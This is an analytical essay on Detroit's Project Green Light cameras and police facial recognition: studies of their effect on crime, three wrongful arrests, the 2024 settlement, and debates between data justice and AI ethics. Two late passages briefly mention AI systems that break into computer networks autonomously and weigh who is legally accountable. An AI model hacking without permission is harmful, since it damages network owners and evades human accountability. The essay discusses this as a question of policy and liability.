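Petty writes that Green Light and programs like it have "shown little to no impact on crime", and that Detroit's homicides and shootings stayed high after it began. Citywide totals can't show whether the program worked, because nobody knows what they would have been without the cameras. In *Estimating the Impact of an Integrated CCTV Program on Crime*, Circo and McGarrell (2021) instead matched 87 of the first Green Light businesses with 201 similar businesses outside the program and counted reported crimes within 200 feet of each. After a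 year, they found no statistically significant effect on violent crime or on disorder, such as public drunkenness. Circo and colleagues (2023) then compared the 560 later addresses with 1,172 others. CrimeSolutions reviewed both studies and rates the program ineffective against violent and disorder crime.

The effect on property crime is less clear. An older federal summary, CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile*, reported a significant fall after one year, but the current reviewers consider the evidence insufficient. In WDET's *Tracked and Traced*, Circo says recorded nonviolent crime tended to rise when a site joined, probably because owners began reporting shoplifting they had previously ignored.

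A four-year evaluation by Michigan State University was more favorable to the program. Ferretti and Hunter report in *Study* that it concluded Green Light likely contributed to a significant decline in carjackings, robberies and shootings. However, other antiviolence programs were running at the same time, and McGarrell, a co-author of the evaluation, conceded to reporters that Green Light's share of the decline was very difficult to specify.

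Petty was close to right about violent crime, although a study that finds no significant effect can still miss a small one. Her alternative, better lighting, has had much the same results. CrimeSolutions rates both street lighting and public cameras as promising against crime in general and ineffective against violence. Green Light businesses also had to install brighter lights, so the Detroit studies tested lights and cameras together. The strongest reason to prefer streetlights is that they don't record who walks under them. Detroit began installing more than 3,000 new ones in July 2026 (Friel and Murphy, 2026, *Detroit begins installing more than 3,000 new streetlights to brighten neighborhoods*).

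### Matches as leads, and three wrongful arrests

The police case for face searches rests on identifying suspects after a crime rather than preventing crime. Mike Duggan, then mayor, described painful conversations with victims' families who knew that police had a picture of the gunman but could not identify him. Michigan Public (2019) reported that Duggan wanted to allow searches in such cases but prohibit live surveillance. Craig credited the software with helping police catch the suspect in a 2019 triple shooting. The police also used it fairly rarely. In BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*, David Martin of Wayne State University said that the number of searches in 2021 was about 1% of the number of violent crimes that year.

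A false facial recognition match should do little harm if detectives treat it only as a lead and check it, as they do with anonymous tips. In three known cases, they did not check well enough. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't show how much the leads help.

Robert Williams's case began with the theft of five watches from a Shinola store in October 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the store's video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's photo. A Detroit detective put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security consultant who had seen the theft only on video. The consultant picked Williams. The detective's report disclosed that the consultant was not an eyewitness, but the warrant was still approved. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front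 of his wife and children and held him for more than 30 hours.

Craig called this "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of James Craig* (2023), he blamed supervisors more than the detective, who was new, and testified that the September 2019 policy would have ruled out the search because the crime was a theft. A lawyer asked what would have happened if the thief had carried a gun. Craig admitted he was speculating, but thought it "highly unlikely" that two analysts and a supervisor would all get it wrong.

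That was in March 2023. The month before, Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking after another false match. In July 2019, before the policy, they had arrested Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos, unlike those of the man in the picture. In both cases, a careful look at the suspect should have raised doubts.

A lineup can't independently check a facial recognition match if the software chose the suspect. The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so its candidate will often resemble the culprit more than the other people in the lineup do. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told Michigan Public (2023) that this procedure "rigs the system". Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests across the country to tainted lineups. Stricter accuracy standards would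 reduce this problem but not remove it, because even the best software will return innocent lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database.

### Did Detroit have nearly half of the known cases?

Petty told Wildgen that Detroit had "nearly half" of the known American cases in which police using facial recognition misidentified someone. She was right at the time, since the city had three of the six known cases in 2023 and the ACLU counted at least seven nationally in 2024. By April 2026 Yu and Wessler's list had grown to 14 cases, and Detroit still had three, or 21%.

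The list has grown partly because older cases were discovered. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, was arrested in 2021 but was not added until 2026. Eleven of the 14 arrests had happened by the end of 2024, so Detroit's true share was by then much less than half. Detroit's cases may have been easier to find because of the lawsuits and public attention.

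The number of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition remains uncertain. LaDonna Crutchfield says Detroit police told her that facial recognition had matched her to a suspect, but the police deny using it, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. Neither she nor Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024, is on the ACLU's list. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads.

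### The 2024 settlement and the rules in 2026

Williams sued Detroit in 2021 and settled in 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or put that person in a lineup without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. They also may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup, as they did in the Williams case. Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, and officers must learn that the technology misidentifies people of color more often, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The 2019 policy did not directly address the lineup problem.

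The police ran nine searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023. The department credits the rules it adopted in August 2024. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because at the 2023 rate police would already have made more than 50 searches by then. Woodruff's lawsuit, filed a year earlier, may have made detectives more cautious.

All nine probe photos listed in the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) showed Black males, and only one search produced a lead. The report attributes seven of the photos to security cameras and only one to "PGL", apparently Project Green Light. Nine searches are too few to say much about accuracy, but they suggest that Project Green Light and the face searches are less closely connected than Petty feared in 2020.

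The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The department confirmed in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. Until the findings are public, people outside the department cannot know whether there were more than three wrongful arrests.

Petty still prefers a ban on facial recognition, with a moratorium as her fallback. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using it, but Green Light has spread. Across the river in Canada, Windsor has installed 51 cameras under its own Project Greenlight and offers businesses up to $5,000 toward the cost, according to Thomson (2026) in *51 cameras now installed as part of Project Greenlight in downtown Windsor*.

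Detroit's police have not paid a facial recognition vendor since 2022, which is roughly what Petty asked for, but they can still ask the Michigan State Police to run a search. Detroit reports these requests to its civilian police board. When BridgeDetroit asked the state for its own count of Detroit's requests since 2020, the state quoted $1,000 for the records.

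## Data justice and AI ethics as ways to judge automated systems, 2023 to 2026

Petty would object to Detroit's face searches even if better software one day made them equally accurate for Black and white residents, because the drivers whose photos police search never agreed to the searches and have little power to stop them. Someone who judges AI mainly by fairness tests would have much less to object to once the searches were equally accurate.

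### What each standard looks for

Lina Dencik, a researcher at Goldsmiths in London, has written much of the academic work on data justice. In *‘Rescuing’ data justice?* (2025), Dencik borrows three questions from the philosopher Nancy Fraser: what justice is about, who can claim it, and how people should settle disputes over it.

Suppose a city uses software to choose which welfare claims to investigate for fraud. An engineer working on fairness will probably define the harm as bias, such as flagging honest Black claimants more often than honest white ones. Supporters of data justice will agree, but will also ask why the city watches welfare claimants more closely than developers who receive tax breaks. The engineer is concerned with each claimant's right to a fair score, but they also count people who stop applying because they fear an investigation. They would also let claimants help choose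 the measure of fairness, which the engineer's employer usually chooses.

Dencik's main complaint is that company ethics programs tend to blame harm on errors or bias in a dataset or an algorithm. A company can fix that kind of problem, usually by collecting more data, and sell the repaired product. If the fraud software performs badly on immigrants, its maker will want more records about immigrants, who may have had little say over the first records.

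This is a fair criticism of companies, some of which have closed their ethics teams when the work conflicted with profit. It is less fair to AI ethics as a whole, since philosophers in the field also ask whether a system should exist. *Data justice* (2022), an essay in *Internet Policy Review* that Dencik co-wrote, accepts that ethics and justice remain closely connected. It uses Linnet Taylor's framework to consider both a right to be seen and represented and a right to withdraw from a database. These rights are close to Petty's wish for Black communities to be "seen, not watched".

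The two fields are separated partly by who reads whose work. In *JUST AI*, Powell (2021) mapped thousands of academic papers and found few links between those on data justice and those on justice within AI ethics. Only a small number of authors connected them.

Dencik also thinks that European campaigners rely too much on individual rights such as privacy, which do little about racism or poverty. But rights can sometimes defeat a whole system, as when Dutch campaigners went to court over SyRI, a system used in welfare, and won on human rights grounds.

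### The June 2023 exchange

Petty argued with two prominent AI scientists about priorities in a June 2023 broadcast, transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. That week, hundreds of researchers, executives and others had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Two signers of recent AI warnings spoke first. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, said that ChatGPT had led him to think machines might match human intelligence in a few years, rather than the many decades he had expected. He wanted regulation that would help with all of AI's risks, including discrimination, bias and privacy. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to prove that very powerful systems are safe before releasing them,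 as drug makers must.

Petty said that women, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Alondra Nelson, had been warning about existing harms for years. She described discrimination by medical algorithms, police surveillance of protesters and false arrests in Detroit, and complained that the "mostly white men" now raising the alarm had not listened.

Tegmark replied that he strongly supported her points about present harms. But he compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention "because it distracts from stroke prevention", and he warned that infighting would help the industry's lobbyists. He added that once everyone was extinct, the other issues would "cease to even matter".

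When the host asked about regulation, Petty said that people who work in ethics had always been willing to cooperate and that companies had pushed them out. She cited Google's dismissal of Gebru, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Bengio then offered what he called a correction. He called the accusations "just false" and said he had worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, since 2016 and had created a group devoted to human rights at his research center.

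Petty returned to the dispute at the end, after a question about police robot dogs. She said she had not meant to attack either man's work and that she greatly respected efforts on racial inequity and ethics in AI. She called for collaboration on harms that people already face, including those from health algorithms, false police matches and the face scans that some agencies require for benefits.

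The factual disagreement was small. Petty's remark was unfair to Bengio, given his record, but that record is little evidence about the hundreds of other signers. On the question of credit, neither man denied that the women had spoken up earlier or explained why their warnings had drawn less attention.

The larger disagreement was about priorities. Tegmark is right that a government can regulate both kinds of risk, but legislators and reporters have limited time, and his remark about extinction implies that one risk should come first, which his cancer analogy leaves out. His preferred remedy, approving software the way regulators approve drugs, would only partly help Detroit. Regulators would check whether face search software works, but might never ask whether the people it searches want it.

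AI has advanced greatly since that broadcast, when chatbots were still new to the public. AI systems can now break into computer networks on their own, and *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) covers the legal problem this creates. Petty had contrasted "futuristic" risks with present ones, but some of the futuristic risks are now present too. This strengthens Bengio's case for working on both, though false arrests remain just as serious.

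### The ethics frameworks Petty relies on

Petty works with AI ethics more than against it. She bases many of her demands on official ethics documents. Her own biography also lists her among 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics in 2021 and on *Business Insider*'s AI Power List for policy and ethics in 2024.

In the 2024 interview, Petty and Bussey discussed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the right to a human alternative. Petty wanted police to follow all five, without exemption. She also recommended the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

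NIST sorts bias into three kinds. Computational and statistical bias can come from unrepresentative data. Human-cognitive bias affects how people read a result, as when a detective trusts a match too much. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices. These categories let Petty argue, with a federal agency's support, that fixing the software is not enough.

In the same interview she called it a mistake to push people into "AI trustworthiness without consent, transparency, and true accountability". She had just endorsed President Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, so she can't have been objecting to the word itself. NIST counts transparency and accountability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it mentions consent only briefly, under privacy. Her objection is therefore strongest on consent, since an agency could do well on most of NIST's list with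 a system that nobody had agreed to.

By Dencik's standard, the Blueprint focuses too much on individuals. Its principles describe what "you" should receive, which offers little to a neighborhood that wants to refuse cameras as a group. Petty's work on community control goes further, and she seems to treat the Blueprint as a minimum that officials could adopt immediately. She told Bussey that many task forces already existed and that officials should act on the recommendations they had.

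### A face search with equal error rates

Suppose police in a city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents buy face search software that makes mistakes equally often for both groups. One search in 50 leads detectives to an innocent person, who is always of the same race as the suspect. In a year, police run 900 searches for Black suspects and 100 for white suspects. The expected number of innocent people they pursue is

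Black residents: 900 × 1/50 = 18

White residents: 100 × 1/50 = 2

A Black resident's risk is nine times as high, even though the software has no racial gap, because the ratio depends only on how often police search for each group. If the vendor halved the error rate, the numbers would fall to nine and one, which would make everyone safer but leave the ratio unchanged.

A vendor can also truthfully claim that its software is equally accurate across races while its searches produce unequal results. Suppose the software falsely matches two people of the same race once in every 100,000 comparisons, and never confuses people of different races. If the database holds 400,000 photos of Black people and 100,000 of white people, a search for a Black suspect will return about four innocent lookalikes and a search for a white suspect about one. A good test would therefore measure errors per search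 of the database that police actually use.

Equal error rates per search would answer one serious objection, that the software works worse on Black faces. They would not show that police had distributed the searches fairly. Police could reply that they search where there are serious crimes and usable pictures, and that victims in those neighborhoods deserve an investigation. That might justify some or all of the difference in searches, but judging it requires records of crimes and searches, which an accuracy test does not contain.

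The lack of consent would also remain. Individual consent is awkward to require in a criminal investigation, because a guilty person would refuse. But most people in a driver's license database are not suspects, and other safeguards could partly replace consent. The public could vote on whether police may search license photos at all, and police could be required to get a judge's approval for each search.

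Greater accuracy strengthens the objection about police power. Software that reliably identifies a robber can just as reliably identify everyone at a protest, and the FBI's COINTELPRO files would have been more dangerous to Black organizers if agents could have identified every face. Lartey (2025), in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, describes regulators struggling to keep pace as AI changes how police monitor people. The AI Now Institute (2025) similarly argues in its *2025 Landscape Report* that the AI industry's harms occur "whether or not the technology even works well".

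A broad AI ethics review can address all of this, since a careful reviewer could demand warrants, search logs and limits on use at protests. The review falls short when an agency only tests accuracy, which is tempting because accuracy is much easier to measure than power.

### The moratorium and its condition

Petty told Wildgen that, without a ban, police should stop using facial recognition "until racial disparities can be eradicated". If this refers only to error rates, it concedes too much, because a vendor could end the moratorium by publishing a good test result, even though the drivers in the database still hadn't agreed to anything.

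However, Petty also said that eradicating disparities would mean rooting out discrimination in research, design, development and use. Use would include the 900 searches for Black suspects in the example above, so equal error rates alone would not end the moratorium. Researchers would also have to consider what they study and for whom, and designers what the software makes easy. Since no American city is likely to remove all discrimination from policing soon, the moratorium could last almost as long as a ban.

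Even this broader condition is incomplete, because a city that watched everyone equally closely would have no racial disparity but, by Petty's own arguments about consent, would still be doing wrong. She also doesn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met. A better version would require public approval and strict limits on use as well as equal treatment, and would give the decision to someone other than the police or the vendor.

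Petty proposed the moratorium because she had reluctantly concluded that most predominantly Black cities were unlikely to pass bans, especially those with a lot of crime. New Orleans had reversed much of its organizers' progress. She said Jackson, Mississippi, still appeared to have a ban, but described the city as about half Black. Jackson was roughly 80% Black in the 2020 census, so it is evidence against her pessimism.

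### Who is responsible for the harm

Petty holds the developers, designers, deployers and buyers of surveillance technology, including the police and other government agencies, responsible for the harm it causes. She also wants computer scientists to take clearer positions on what their inventions do to communities.

With a list this long, everyone on it can blame someone else. A vendor can say its software only suggests names, and a detective can say the software suggested the wrong one. It would help to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor should answer for errors it failed to disclose, the city for buying the system without adequate safeguards, and the detective for making an arrest without independent evidence.

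Petty also avoids the word "hallucinations", which AI companies use for a chatbot's confident false statements. She thinks it makes ChatGPT seem like an independent being that makes its own mistakes, which "minimizes who can be held accountable". The word does describe a real technical problem, because engineers often can't predict a particular false answer. But they know that false answers will occur, and the company decides when to release the product, what to warn users about and which uses to allow. A carmaker is likewise responsible for bad brakes even if it couldn't predict which car would crash.

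Petty considers fines insufficient because large companies can pay them and continue as before. She praised the Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition that falsely identified customers as shoplifters, and barred it from using the technology for five years. The ban prevented further harm, which a fine alone would not have done.

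AI systems that hack by themselves are a harder case because the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and a developer may never have intended the break-in. Petty's approach works better in civil law, where a court can hold a company liable for carelessness. The court could reasonably ask what the developer knew about the system's abilities and how well it had contained the system.

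### Federal policy after January 2025, and Petty's recent work

Most of the federal support that Petty relied on has since weakened or disappeared. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked both of the Biden orders she had recommended, one on racial equity and one on AI. The Blueprint was never binding, so agencies could ignore it. The NIST framework was also voluntary, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

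Petty had also hoped for stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge rules that hurt one group more than another. These cases are often the most practical way to challenge a biased algorithm because they do not require proof that a programmer meant to discriminate. The consumer bureau's new leadership dismissed the team of technologists led by Erie Meyer, according to an event page from the University of Virginia.

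Alondra Nelson, who led the White House office that produced the Blueprint, told BigDATAwire in 2025 that several organizations had scaled back their reviews of AI before deploying it, though others still considered safety and rights a priority.

Petty had told Bussey that "there is no blue, red AI harm" and hoped both parties would support these principles. She was right that a false match can hurt anyone, but the policies depended heavily on which party held the White House. She had also asked for legislation, which would have been harder to undo. The local measures in Detroit have lasted better because a new president cannot revoke a city ordinance or a court settlement by executive order.

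Petty's more recent work has focused on who is shaping Detroit. According to her biography, her arts organization pursues racial, environmental, data and digital justice. She and Gilliard gave a talk on tech billionaires on February 24, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Privacy@Michigan* (2026). They discussed drones, defense contractors and the World Economic Forum's interest in bringing its Davos summit to Detroit, where the median household income is under $40,000, according to the University of Michigan.
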